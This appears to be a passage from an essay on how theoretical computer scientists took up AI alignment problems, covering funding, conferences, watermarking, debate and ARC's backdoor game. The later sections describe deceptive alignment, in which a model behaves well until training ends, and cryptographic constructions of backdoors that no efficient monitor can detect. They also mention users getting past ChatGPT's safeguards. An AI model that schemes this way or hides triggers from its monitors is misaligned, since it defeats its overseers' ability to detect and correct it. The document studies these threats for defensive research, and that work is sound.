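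People who identified more with the Orthodox side thought Aaronson had misdescribed them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied that half of the eight contrasts were unfair. He said the Orthodox would love mainstream science to get involved, but it changes too slowly. He added that if Aaronson's complaint was that they share research with AI companies before publishing it in journals, that was only a disagreement about strategy. He also asked how the failures of an image generator could teach anyone to align an AI that might be deceiving them. A commenter in an online discussion, *Scott Aaronson on Reform AI Alignment*, complained that the labels would divide the field and strengthen the idea that AI safety is a religion. The essay is therefore better evidence of how the safety community looked to a sympathetic theorist than of what its members believed.

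Respectability also mattered. In 2022 Aaronson admitted that he had kept his distance from AI alignment until he could point to systems like GPT-3 if anybody questioned the topic. He said in his defence that he could think of almost no research programmes that had succeeded over decades against the opposition of mainstream science, but he conceded the argument might be self-serving.

### Rogaway's case for choosing differently

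The cryptographer Phillip Rogaway thinks his colleagues rely too much on their taste in puzzles when choosing problems. In *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2015), a response to Edward Snowden's revelations about mass surveillance, he wrote that most academic cryptographers see their field as a fun, deep and politically neutral game. In his view, cryptography always shifts power from some people to others, so cryptographers have a duty to choose problems that do some social good. Bristol Cryptography Blog's *Study group* (2016) summarised this duty as working out which way one's research pushes the world and deciding accordingly. Rogaway's concern was surveillance rather than AI, but his argument applies to any problem that theorists neglect because it doesn't look like their kind of problem.

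Rogaway's best evidence is a comparison of two papers from the early 1980s. Goldwasser and Micali's paper introduced the approach to encryption behind today's recipe, and David Chaum's showed how to hide who is emailing whom. By October 2015 they had similar numbers of citations, 3,818 and 4,481. Rogaway looked at the ten most cited papers that cited each one and found that the two groups had no journal or conference in common. The papers citing Goldwasser and Micali appeared at the main cryptography and theory conferences, while those citing Chaum appeared mostly in places Rogaway had never heard of.

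Rogaway rejects the obvious explanation, that Goldwasser and Micali offered precise definitions and Chaum didn't, because he thinks Chaum's problem can be treated just as rigorously. But the first formal definition for Chaum's method came only in 2003, more than 20 years after he proposed it. If Rogaway is right, the definition was missing because cryptographers had ignored the problem, though it may also have been hard to find. The top ten papers are a small sample, but the example is a reason not to assume that theorists would work on a problem if only it had a definition.

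Rogaway follows the recipe himself. His project on anonymous messaging uses a conventional cryptographic definition and avoids what he calls the fuzzy concepts of much earlier work. He and his colleagues also studied what happens when a government secretly replaces encryption software with a sabotaged version. They found that almost all encryption schemes of the most basic type, in which both sides share a key, are easy to subvert, but that it is also easy to design schemes that aren't. Such sabotage is a form of kleptography, which is also part of the background to the 2022 backdoor paper. Rogaway took up the subject because of politics, and Goldwasser and her co-authors because of concern about dishonest contractors, but they used much the same methods.

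### Three explanations

Money aside, three things plausibly explain why theorists took up some problems relevant to alignment and left others alone: intellectual ancestry, missing definitions and cultural distance.

If ancestry explains which problems theorists take up, they should work on problems that descend from their earlier ones, using tools they already have. Theory should also reach the safety community through people who trained as theorists. Both predictions hold. Goldwasser helped to develop the signatures and interactive proofs that her later work on AI relies on. Aaronson says that in trying to bring complexity theory to AI safety, he was following his former student Christiano, who had already done more than anyone else to do so. But ancestry predicts timing poorly, as the long wait for the signature-based backdoor shows. The explanation is also hard to refute, because nearly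 all research descends from earlier work.

If the missing-definitions explanation is right, theorists should work on the parts of alignment that somebody can define, and more should join them once a good definition appears. This has happened with both backdoors and watermarks. But theorists don't take up every important problem that can be defined, as Rogaway's example shows, and the backdoor paper shows that a missing definition doesn't always put them off. Their choice probably depends on whether a definition seems achievable.

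If cultural distance explains theorists' choices, they should avoid the safety community while it seems disreputable, work on related problems under other names, and join once the subject becomes respectable. Aaronson's own account fits this pattern well. Goldwasser may fit it too, since she spoke of trust for years before she spoke of safety, although she hasn't given culture as a reason. But worrying about AI became respectable at the same time as AI began to produce useful data and new adversaries, so the timing alone can't show which of these changes brought theorists in.

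Aaronson's time at OpenAI is a better test, because cultural distance could no longer explain much once he had joined the safety team. If theorists choose problems that descend from their own field, he should have taken up interactive proofs, which his colleagues also favoured. Instead he began with watermarking. He could state precisely what he wanted to prove about watermarking, but not about interactive proofs. More than three years after he started, he said that he still had no systematic answer to what theorists can do for alignment, only a collection of examples. His is only one case, but it suggests that missing definitions can hold back even a willing, well-connected theorist on a safety team.

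UK AISI's alignment team appears to be acting on this explanation. It plans to look for gaps in the most promising approaches to alignment and turn them into well-defined problems in existing fields, including theoretical computer science.

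## Who paid for the work, and where was it presented?

General science grants, fellowships and companies paid for much of the work that began outside the safety community, and researchers mostly presented it at theory conferences. By contrast, the inventors of debate were salaried employees of OpenAI.

The table covers ten papers from the three families of results. FOCS and STOC are the two leading general conferences in theoretical computer science, and ITCS is a smaller one. CRYPTO covers cryptography, COLT learning theory, and ICML machine learning. A dash marks missing information.

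| Paper | Authors' employers | Funders | Where it appeared | Does the introduction mention alignment or AI safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undetectable backdoors, Goldwasser and colleagues | UC Berkeley, Simons Institute, MIT, Institute for Advanced Study | None named in the conference version | FOCS 2022 | No |
| Backdoor removal, Goldwasser and colleagues | UC Berkeley, MIT | US National Science Foundation, Simons Foundation | STOC 2025 | No |
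| Green-list watermark, Kirchenbauer and colleagues | University of Maryland | Include the US National Science Foundation | ICML 2023 | No |
| Undetectable watermarks, Christ and colleagues | Columbia, UC Berkeley, Tel Aviv University | US National Science Foundation, JPMorgan Chase, LexisNexis Risk Solutions, Algorand Foundation | COLT 2024 | No |
| *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* | Columbia, UC Berkeley | Google | CRYPTO 2024 | No |
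| PAC verification | UC Berkeley, Weizmann Institute, Technion | — | ITCS 2021 | No |
| Self-proving models | UC Berkeley, Apple | — | Online, 2024 | — |
| *AI safety via debate* | OpenAI | OpenAI, as employer | Online, 2018 | Yes |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind, as employer | ICML 2024 | Yes |
| ARC's paper on backdoor defence | ARC | — | ITCS 2025 | — |

None of the first six introductions mentions alignment or AI safety. In the paper by Christ and colleagues, the words "AI safety" appear only in the reference list, in the title of Aaronson's 2022 lecture. Their introduction opens with a paragraph about homework cheating, and they then reveal that a language model wrote it. The backdoor-removal paper discusses ARC's definitions, but not why an alignment organisation would care about backdoors.

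The last three papers came from inside the safety community and share no authors with the other seven. The two groups do share some venues. ICML accepted both the green-list watermark and doubly-efficient debate, and ITCS accepted both PAC verification and ARC's paper. Rogaway's comparison of two traditions in cryptography found no such overlap.

These ten papers are a small sample of well-known examples, not a random selection, and they aren't independent of each other. Only 26 people wrote them. Goldwasser co-wrote four, and eight others co-wrote two each. Six of the seven outside papers come from a single chain of collaborators. Goldwasser worked on the two backdoor papers and the papers on PAC verification and self-proving models. Her co-author Zamir worked on undetectable watermarks, and his co-authors Christ and Gunn later wrote the paper on pseudorandom codes. The table is therefore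 good evidence about how one network of cryptographers works, but weaker evidence about theorists in general.

### Money that leaves the topic open

For most theory grants from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the researcher proposes her own line of work to a broad standing programme, and other scientists judge the proposal. The grant then helps pay for her time, students and travel for several years. If she finds a better problem partway through, she can usually work on that instead.

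Grant numbers give a rough way to check whether the funding came before the research topic. The first two digits of an NSF grant number are the fiscal year in which the researchers applied. Christ and colleagues acknowledge grants 1763970, 2107187 and 2212233, which date from applications in fiscal 2017, 2021 and 2022. Fiscal 2022 ended that September, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the applicants are unlikely to have promised a watermark for chatbots. NSF grant 2154149, which supported the backdoor-removal paper, dates from an application in fiscal 2021, before the 2022 paper introduced the undetectable backdoors that the later paper removes.

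The check is less conclusive for later work. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (October 2024) acknowledges grant 2312242. The grant's applicants sought it in fiscal 2023, when they could well have had chatbots in mind.

The Simons Foundation, a private charity that funds mathematics and basic science, attaches even fewer conditions to some of its money. Its Investigator awards support established scientists for years without tying them to a particular project. One of these awards helped pay for the backdoor-removal paper.

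Company funding was more varied. A Google PhD fellowship supported Sam Gunn while he worked on pseudorandom codes. Christ did her part of the work on open-source watermarks as a student researcher at Google, and an Amazon Research Award also supported that paper. Google has a commercial interest in watermarks, having deployed its own. But a fellowship supports a student, who normally chooses the problem with an adviser.

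Banks and blockchain organisations also funded some of this work. JPMorgan Chase and the Algorand Foundation supported the undetectable watermark. The foundation promotes a blockchain founded by Silvio Micali, Goldwasser's long-time collaborator. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* had funders including JPMorgan, Visa, the Stellar Development Foundation (which supports another blockchain), the NSF, and the research offices of the US Air Force and Army. These organisations need signatures, encryption and proofs for their own purposes. They therefore have reasons to support good cryptographers whatever those cryptographers think about AI, and research on AI text probably benefited from the demand for secure payments.

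This is evidence of who supported the authors while they worked, but it doesn't prove that anybody paid for a particular theorem. The backdoor-removal paper, for example, says only that its funders supported three of its four authors "in part".

Funders in the safety community paid for some of the early watermarking research, even when the researchers worked at universities. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, from December 2023, acknowledges both an Open Philanthropy award and a gift from Open Philanthropy to Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of its authors. Theorists received larger sums later, through Coefficient Giving's grant to Aaronson and through The Alignment Project.

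### Programmes that set the topic

Some funders choose a problem first and then look for researchers to work on it. In 2019 IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI, a programme to find software that can detect hidden triggers in trained models. Research teams submit detectors, and government testers try them on a mix of clean and tampered models.

TrojAI's subject is close to that of the 2022 backdoor paper, but in such a programme a team that has promised a detector gets little credit for proving that some backdoors defeat every efficient detector. Cryptographers value such a proof as highly as a working system, and an open-ended grant lets them pursue either. TrojAI does show that backdoors were a recognised security problem by 2019, so the four theorists didn't need alignment research to alert them to the subject.

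The NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme is a better test of what happens when a funder names AI safety as the topic. In 2023, the NSF offered $20 million in partnership with Open Philanthropy and its main funder, Good Ventures. It called for proposals that year and again in 2024. The programme was an early attempt to bring academics into the field through a public science agency, with help from a leading safety funder.

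The programme mostly attracted a different group of academics. According to *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025, most of the programme's investigators came from control theory, formal methods (the mathematical checking of software and hardware) and the study of machines that combine software with physical parts. This fits the programme's original concern, the safety of robots, vehicles and other autonomous systems that learn. In those fields, "safe" can have a precise meaning, such as that a small drone never hits the ceiling or a car never exceeds the speed limit. An engineer can describe the set of safe states and try to prove that the machine never leaves it.

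The workshop's participants found it much harder to define safety for chatbots or medical advice. They divided the existing definitions into three kinds, concerning the system's state, its resistance to adversaries, and its effects on its users. They agreed that safety had no single concise definition, a complaint theorists also make about alignment.

Alur also invited researchers from outside the programme, including people who work on machine learning theory. *Science of Safe AI* names four communities whose ideas the field should combine: human-AI interaction, machine learning theory, foundation models and formal methods. Cryptography isn't one of them, although one of the four working groups discussed attacks and defences. Naming a topic clearly influenced who applied, but most applicants already had a definition of safety they could use. The programme seems to have had little to do with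 the cryptographic results, which had other funding.

The report also argues that safety is a good subject for academics with government grants, because it is hard to make money from and companies therefore give it a lower priority. This argument is weaker for watermarks and backdoors, since banks, Google and Amazon have all supported research on them. It applies better to problems like how a model behaves in new situations, where a solution would help everyone and a customer may not notice that it is missing.

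### What conferences reward

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, so the committees that choose the papers strongly influence which problems young researchers take up. At FOCS, STOC, CRYPTO and the Theory of Cryptography Conference (TCC), a committee of theorists reads the submissions, consults outside experts and usually accepts a minority of the papers. A submission normally needs a precise statement and a full proof. The committee then judges whether the question is interesting and whether the answer is surprising or difficult. The ITCS committee has similar standards of proof but explicitly looks for new concepts and models, so the conference suits papers that propose a definition.

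CRYPTO 2024 provides a good example of what reviewers can catch. The pseudorandom codes of Christ and Gunn rely partly on the assumption that no efficient algorithm can tell a truly random list of $n$-bit strings from a list in which every string has an even number of 1s in the same few hidden positions. Longer lists make this pattern easier to find. Christ and Gunn had let the length of the list grow in proportion to $n$ because this made the notation more convenient.

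An anonymous reviewer pointed out that a theorem in a recent paper implied the assumption was false for lists that long. The fix was to let the list grow more slowly, like $n^{1-c}$ for some constant $c>0$, which avoids the attack. All the results in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* still hold.

The same revision fixed a gap in the proof that the watermark survives editing. A long response contains several codewords, and the proof assumed that the errors in each one were independent of the secret key. But a language model chooses later words partly based on earlier ones, which already contain codewords made with the key, so the errors could depend on it. Christ and Gunn solved this by scrambling each codeword with its own random string. Experiments would probably not have revealed either problem, since the watermark could have worked well in practice even though the theorem about it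 was wrong.

Machine learning conferences are much larger, with thousands of submissions, and reviewers there usually expect experiments. Two 2023 papers on watermarking show the difference. Kirchenbauer and colleagues, at ICML, tested their method on a language model with billions of parameters and gave a statistical test whose results a non-specialist can interpret. They accepted a negligible effect on text quality. A company that wanted to deploy a watermark would learn more from their paper than from the COLT paper by Christ and colleagues, which would be more useful to a theorist looking for a new problem. Christ and colleagues devoted much of their 15 pages to definitions, which they consider their main contribution, and left most of the proofs to a longer version.

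The boundary isn't strict. ICML accepted the doubly-efficient debate paper, which consists mainly of theorems, and Jonathan Katz, a well-known cryptographer, co-wrote the green-list watermark paper.

Members of the Alignment Forum can post without review, and readers comment and vote afterwards. This suits questions that are important but still vague, which a theory committee would probably reject. The post by Irving and Marshall that led to *How to Avoid Debate* is an example. But nobody has to check a post carefully, so finding mistakes depends on a reader having the skill and interest.

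These norms give theorists a professional reason to prefer precisely defined problems. A doctoral student in theory needs papers at the main theory conferences to get an academic job. A theorem about backdoors is easier to submit there than an essay about whether a model might deceive its developers, and the committee doesn't require any particular view of AI risk. ITCS accepted ARC's paper, which suggests that coming from an alignment organisation is no barrier if the mathematics is good. *AI safety via debate* would have been harder to get accepted, since its novelty wasn't in the mathematics.

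### The Simons Institute

The Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing is probably the most important meeting place for theorists. It opened at Berkeley in 2012 with $60 million from the Simons Foundation. Each year it chooses a few topics, invites researchers to spend a semester there on one of them, and holds workshops of about a week on narrower questions. Visitors can start projects with people they would otherwise see only at conferences, and postdoctoral researchers can stay longer.

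Goldwasser became the institute's director in 2018, and the conference version of the 2022 backdoor paper lists it as one of her affiliations. The position made it easier for her to notice what other fields wanted from theory and to bring people together.

The institute also helped bring ideas from OpenAI to universities. Aaronson gave his much-cited 2023 talk on watermarking at a workshop there on large language models.

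In 2024–25 the institute ran a longer programme on language models and transformers, the type of neural network they are built on. A workshop in October 2024 covered alignment, trust, watermarking and copyright together. Theorists probably find this grouping more natural than many alignment researchers do.

The workshop in April 2025 was closer to the safety community's concerns. The institute organised it with IVADO, an AI research consortium based in Montreal. IVADO's *Safety-Guaranteed LLMs* (2025) describes the event as "futuristic" in flavour and its subject as keeping a superintelligent language model safe and aligned with humans. The organisers were Yoshua Bengio and Siva Reddy from Montreal, Sasha Rush of Cornell, and the Berkeley theorist Umesh Vazirani.

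The agenda lists 23 speakers:

- **Theorists: 3.** Goldwasser, Boaz Barak and Georgios Piliouras. Barak was by then working at OpenAI as well as Harvard, so he could count as a safety researcher too.
- **Safety researchers, judged by their employer or role: 7.** Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, Jacob Hilton of ARC, Ethan Perez of Anthropic, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Daniel Murfet of Timaeus, Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute, and David Dalrymple, who ran the Safeguarded AI programme at a UK government research agency.
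- **Other academics, mostly in machine learning: 13.** Six of them had links to IVADO.

Counting by subject would put more people in the second group. Michael Cohen of Berkeley, for example, spoke about the risk that advanced AI agents cause human extinction, and Bengio has become one of the best-known people warning about such risks. But theorists were a small minority however one counts the others, even though a theory institute helped run the event.

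"Theory" also had a broader meaning there. IVADO's examples of theoretical foundations are the Bayesian approach, which concerns how a system should represent uncertainty, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards. Neither comes from cryptography or complexity theory. Piliouras spoke about efficient debate, Irving asked whether scalable oversight could provide guarantees, and Goldwasser asked what the theory of cryptography can say about AI safety. No talk title mentions watermarking.

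Still, the workshop brought together people who had worked on similar problems separately. Four of the speakers, Goldwasser, Irving, Piliouras and Hilton, had between them co-written seven of the ten papers in the table, all but the three on watermarking. Hilton's paper and the backdoor-removal paper that Goldwasser co-wrote came out within about two months of each other in 2024, with different definitions of defending a model against a backdoor. Seven months later, Hilton and Goldwasser both spoke at the workshop.

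### A subject with its own workshop and course

By 2026 theorists were encouraging each other to do this work. A three-day workshop at STOC in Salt Lake City that June covered what theory could contribute to trustworthy AI. STOC's *The Role of Theory in Trustworthy & Interpretable AI* (2026) argues that recent progress in generative AI has mostly not used the foundations that theorists have developed, and that ideas from cryptography, learning theory, statistics and social choice (the mathematics of combining people's preferences) have already produced practical tools. It calls trustworthy AI "a natural and fertile area" for theorists.

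Theorists use "natural" as high praise, and the organisers applied it here to a whole area that includes alignment. But they chose the alignment question of how to make AI systems reflect the diverse preferences of society. Social choice theorists have studied how to combine conflicting preferences for decades, so this version of the problem already has definitions and theorems. Whether a capable model will keep trying to do what people want is a different question, and it may fall under safety, which STOC lists separately without defining it. The workshop is good evidence that theorists now welcome AI topics at their main conference, but weaker evidence that they have taken up the problems that worry the safety community most.

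The course that Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan taught at MIT in spring 2026 shows the same selection in more detail. Of its 26 sessions, five were on privacy and about five were on verification, including one on PAC verification and two on self-proving models. Watermarking, backdoors and alignment had two sessions each, and the second alignment session covered the computing power a model uses while producing its answer. Alignment's share is small, but the topic now appears in the syllabus beside encryption and interactive proofs.

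The course required students to know algorithms and introductory machine learning, but nothing about AI risk. According to its description, the course aimed to "identify concrete problems in trustworthy ML" that would benefit from cryptography, and each student had to complete a final project. Topics in theoretical computer science often become established when a professor presents a definition and a list of open questions, and a student solves one of them. The teaching assistant, Neekon Vafa, had already followed this path, co-writing the backdoor-removal paper and, with Bogdanov and Rosen, the 2026 construction.

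Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan, Yael Kalai and Jonathan Shafer also run a reading group on machine learning and cryptography, where researchers can present unfinished work. Vafa described the new backdoor there in October 2025, nine months before the paper appeared. A week earlier, Greg Gluch, a postdoctoral researcher at the Simons Institute who works with Goldwasser, had presented a proof that filters which can't see inside a model aren't enough to align it. His talk was explicitly about AI safety, and he concluded that people who audit an AI system need access to its weights.

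## What did alignment researchers do with the results?

ARC did more with the backdoor results than anyone else in the safety community. Its researchers modified the 2022 problem to resemble a danger they already worried about, then proved new theorems about it. Other alignment researchers mostly cited the work on backdoors and watermarks in passing, and some doubted that they could learn much from worst-case theorems about how ordinary training goes wrong. Alignment researchers had, however, started the work on debate themselves.

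### Backdoors as a model of deception

ARC was interested in the danger of deceptive alignment, also called scheming, in which an AI system realises that it is in training, behaves well until training ends, and then stops cooperating. In a short talk to alignment researchers, *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton (2024) pointed out that current training methods improve a model's average performance on familiar kinds of input but guarantee little about its worst behaviour. A deceptive model and a cooperative one could get the same scores throughout training.

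The Alignment Research Center's post *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares a deceptive model to a backdoored one, and a cooperative model to the same model before anyone tampered with it. The trigger is whatever lets the model detect that training is over. Nobody plants this trigger on purpose, so the training process takes the attacker's place in the analogy.

The 2022 white-box theorem looks like bad news for alignment, because if no feasible inspection can tell a tampered model from an honest one, perhaps none can tell a deceptive model from a cooperative one. ARC's researchers noticed that developers don't have to settle this before release, since they can also check each input for the trigger as it arrives. If a monitor catches the trigger in time, the developers can block the model's answer.

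The Alignment Research Center (ARC) was working on a similar idea before it published on backdoors. In a 2023 notice, *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, ARC wrote that its theory team hoped to explain mathematically why a network does well on its training data, then flag any new input that caused something unusual inside the network. ARC called this mechanistic anomaly detection. The idea had no formal definition, and backdoors offered a way to study part of it precisely.

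### The game

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* describes a game between an attacker and a defender. Let $\mathcal F$ be a class of functions that output 0 or 1, such as all neural networks of a certain size.

1. The attacker chooses an original function $f$ from $\mathcal F$ and a distribution $\mathcal D$ of ordinary inputs.
2. A random draw from $\mathcal D$ determines the trigger, $x^*$.
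3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal F$ that differs from $f$ on the trigger but on very few other inputs:

$$f^*(x^*)\neq f(x^*)\quad\text{and}\quad \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}[f^*(x)\neq f(x)]\le\varepsilon.$$

4. The defender receives either the original function with a fresh random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must say which it is.

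The random trigger is the least realistic rule, but the defender needs it. An attacker who could choose the trigger could pick two functions that disagree on a single input and use that input as the trigger. Either function could equally well be the original, so the defender could only guess.

The order of the steps matters for a similar reason. Suppose every function in $\mathcal F$ outputs 1 on exactly one input. If the attacker knew the trigger before choosing the original function, he could choose an original that outputs 1 on the trigger and a "backdoored" function that outputs 1 on some other random input. He would have removed a backdoor instead of adding one, and the defender could not tell the difference, because in both cases the defender would see a function with its single 1 in a random place and an unrelated input.

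In ARC's game, the defender sees the suspicious input, and the trigger is one particular input that the attacker didn't choose. In the 2022 setting, the inspector had to judge the model without seeing an altered input, and the keyholder could alter almost any input to flip the answer. But ARC's attacker may pick any function in the class, while the white-box attacker of 2022 could tamper only with the random numbers. Like ARC's defender, the smoothing defence of 2022 works on each input as it arrives, but it needs the honest model's answers to vary smoothly, which ARC's definition doesn't require.

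### What ARC proved

The first theorem gives the defender unlimited computing power. Success then depends on $\varepsilon$ and on the VC dimension of the class, a standard measure of how flexible a class of functions is. The VC dimension, $d$, is the size of the largest set of inputs that the functions in the class can label in every possible way. For neural networks, ARC treats it as similar to the number of parameters. The defender's best possible chance of winning is

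$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. Suppose $d$ is a million and the backdoor changes one answer in a billion. The constants in the proof then give the defender at least about a 98.5% chance of winning. If the backdoor changes one answer in a million, the proof guarantees nothing better than a coin flip.

To win, the defender labels a batch of random inputs with the suspect function, then uses those labels to predict how an ordinary function in the class would answer the suspicious input. In the first example, a batch would contain about 200 million inputs and have at most a 20% chance of including one that the backdoor affects, so most batches would reflect only the original behaviour. The defender repeats this with new batches, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and flags the input if the vote differs from the suspect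 function's answer. ARC's researchers adapted the method from a 2022 paper by Steve Hanneke and colleagues on poisoned training data.

The exact version takes exponential time, so ARC also considered defenders limited to efficient algorithms. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class from examples, the same defence is efficient. But some classes are easier to defend than to learn. ARC's best example is decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no tests that lead to answers at endpoints, called leaves.

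When all inputs are equally likely, a defender can detect a decision tree's backdoor trigger by following the suspicious input down the tree and counting the tests. A random input has a $2^{-40}$ chance of reaching any particular leaf 40 tests down, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, it has at most about a one-in-a-billion chance of going that deep. The trigger is random, so it almost certainly reaches a shallow leaf in the original tree. If it also reached a shallow leaf in the backdoored tree, the two trees would disagree on many other inputs, which the rules forbid. The trigger must therefore go unusually deep in the backdoored tree, where the defender can detect it by its depth.

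ARC calls this a mechanistic defence because it looks at how the function computes its output. The defender doesn't have to learn anything or run the function on any other input. But the approach may be hard to extend. Thomas Read found a logical formula with a backdoor whose trigger can't be caught by looking for unusual combinations of inputs at each AND or OR, because every combination is fairly common on random inputs. The method might work if the defender rewrote the formula first, but nobody had worked out a general way to do this.

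The most discouraging theorem concerns Boolean circuits, which combine AND, OR and NOT operations and can compute essentially anything a neural network can. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing against every circuit of reasonable size. The attacker starts with a circuit that computes a pseudorandom function using a secret key $K$, then "punctures" the key at the trigger. The punctured key still gives the right answer on every other input, but to anyone who has only this key, the right answer on the trigger looks like a coin flip. The attacker writes the wrong answer for the trigger into the circuit and obfuscates the whole circuit, so the defender can't see that it treats one input specially. The backdoored circuit's output differs from the original's on only one of the $2^n$ inputs.

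Unlike in the 2022 theorems, the defender here fails even when it can see the trigger. So monitoring each input avoids the 2022 result only for some classes of function.

### Would ordinary training produce anything like this?

ARC's researchers agree that ordinary training is unlikely to produce a scrambled circuit with a punctured key. But they argue that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense, since most networks remain largely unreadable to the people who study them. This claim is plausible but weaker than the theorem. An efficient algorithm may still be able to analyse a network that people find hard to understand, and nobody has shown that training hides anything as thoroughly as cryptography can.

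Hilton describes the attacker as a worst-case assumption about the training process. It is most useful when the defender wins, because the defence then works against every backdoor the rules allow. A loss shows only that a defence would need more information or a weaker attacker. Hilton concluded from the circuit theorem that it helps to know how a model was built, since a defender who knew the secret key could calculate the correct answer and compare it with the circuit's. Developers of a deceptive model would have this kind of information because they can examine the training data and watch the model as it learns. Eric Neyman of ARC has since turned the value of training records into a question in complexity theory.

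The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also acknowledges a more serious weakness in the analogy. Training would probably correct a model that misbehaved much more often than once in every $d$ examples, so any deception that survives should be rare enough for the defender in the positive theorem to win. But the defender wins by learning a replacement from random inputs that probably miss the trigger. A deceptive model would choose when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation, so its trigger would not be random. The replacement might also become deceptive for whatever reason the first model did. ARC concludes that this defence probably exploits a flaw in the analogy, so its researchers are more interested in mechanistic defences, even though they have few examples of them.

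They also suggest changing the game, for instance by limiting the attacker's computing budget or by letting the defender see every step of the attacker's computation, as a stand-in for watching training. Either change would make the attacker more like a real training process, but researchers would not learn from either one whether training produces deceptive models.

Goldwasser and her fellow cryptographers had less need to defend the worst-case assumption in their 2022 paper, since a dishonest company would look for the worst case on purpose. They called their white-box construction a proof of concept and argued that the ability to plant backdoors is "inherent in natural settings". The objection to assuming the worst case matters only when someone applies their theorem to a model that nobody has sabotaged.

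Some recent evidence bears on what ordinary training can hide. Kaneko fine-tuned four language models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to give a fixed response when a list of 16 numbers satisfied a secret rule. A second copy of each model played the defender and tried to learn the rule from the same number of labelled lists. The experiment used two rules:

- **Easy rule.** The number in one secret position is at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the backdoored models applied the rule correctly to 86–94% of new lists, and the defenders learned it almost as well.
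- **Hard rule.** A secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, modulo 1,024, is at least 512. Learning this kind of rule is related to the lattice problems used in cryptography. Attackers and defenders both stayed at about 50% on new lists, even though the backdoored models had memorised most of their training examples.

Training on labelled examples did not produce a backdoor that worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from the defender. Kaneko notes that every known cryptographic backdoor gets into the model another way, such as through the random numbers used in training, direct changes to the weights or, in ARC's game, the attacker's free choice of function. The result supports the doubt about worst-case constructions, at least for models of this size and rules that they learn from labels. It is less reassuring about deceptive alignment, because Kaneko's defender needs labelled examples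 of the trigger, and the developers of a deceptive model might have none until it misbehaved.

### What two alignment agendas cited

Two long papers from spring 2024 show how alignment researchers used this theory when it wasn't their main subject. They are a small sample, and both came out before ARC's paper and the debate protocols of 2025 and 2026.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024), written by more than 40 researchers, sets out 18 challenges and over 200 research questions. It cites the 2022 backdoor paper and the work of Hong, Carlini and Kurakin on handmade backdoors for the claim that backdoors built with white-box access can be harder to remove than those that come from poisoned data. It adds that nobody had yet demonstrated such attacks on large language models.

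In the same passage, Anwar and colleagues ask how to detect backdoors in trained language models, but they don't mention the main point of the 2022 paper, that in some cases no efficient method can detect them. They give more attention to "Sleeper Agents", an experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues found that standard safety training usually did little to remove a backdoor from a model. That result was probably more useful to somebody planning experiments on language models.

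They discuss watermarks under misuse, as a way to trace malicious uses of AI. They cite a follow-up study by Kirchenbauer and colleagues as a sign that watermarking could help, but say its effectiveness is unclear. One source for this doubt is *Watermarks in the Sand*, an impossibility result for strong watermarks by Ben Edelman, the theorist Boaz Barak and others. Here the theory did affect the agenda, since one of the agenda's questions is whether robust watermarks are possible at all.

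Debate gets the most serious treatment. Anwar and colleagues complain that proposals for scalable oversight are vague and often leave out important technical details. They suggest that proving how well such methods resist subversion by an AI might matter more than testing them, and cite both the 2020 work on obfuscated arguments and the 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate. But in their discussion of oversight, they cite none of the older work on interactive proofs and don't mention PAC verification.

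In the second paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues use cryptography only as a warning about testing. They argue that testing can't give enough confidence in a powerful AI system, partly because a backdoor could be cryptographically hard to detect for anyone who doesn't know the trigger. They want a mathematical model of the world, a precise statement of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the AI stays within those limits.

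That is close to what Goldwasser and colleagues proved, but Dalrymple and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Guo and colleagues for it. The rest of their argument doesn't depend on the example. They then give a more familiar one, in which OpenAI had evaluated ChatGPT for months and users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Their verifier also has little in common with the one in an interactive proof. It checks a formal guarantee about an AI's effects on the world, whereas the verifier in an interactive proof questions an untrusted prover.

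### Doubts outside the papers

A comment on Aaronson's 2025 talk about theory and alignment suggests a similar gap between theory and practice. The commenter, who admitted to being fairly uninformed, considered watermarking almost useless. They liked ARC's work but suspected that it would need more experimental progress in understanding neural networks. They agreed that complexity theory should have a lot to contribute to debate, but thought the biggest obstacle was putting the theory into practice. A single comment is weak evidence of what alignment researchers think, but these doubts match the limits that the theorists themselves describe.

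Aaronson accepts part of the worst-case objection. He expects that cryptography could, in the worst case, hide some facts about a network from anyone who reads its weights. He is therefore drawn to questions about more typical networks, such as Christiano's no-coincidence conjecture, which starts from networks with random weights.

### How long it took, and who made the connection

The delay between a theorem and its use in alignment varied from decades to a few weeks.

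| Result | First appeared | Use in alignment work | Delay | Who made the connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation as a game between two players | 1981 | Debate proposal, 2018 | 37 years | Irving, Christiano and Amodei |
| Undetectable backdoors | April 2022 | ARC's backdoor game, September 2024 | 29 months | Christiano, Hilton, Victor Lecomte and Mark Xu |
| Green-list watermark | January 2023 | Follow-up study cited in a research agenda, April 2024 | 15 months | Anwar and colleagues |
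| Doubly-efficient debate | November 2023 | Begun as alignment research | None | Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras |
| Backdoor removal | November 2024 | Discussed in ARC's revised paper, November 2024 | Under three weeks | ARC |

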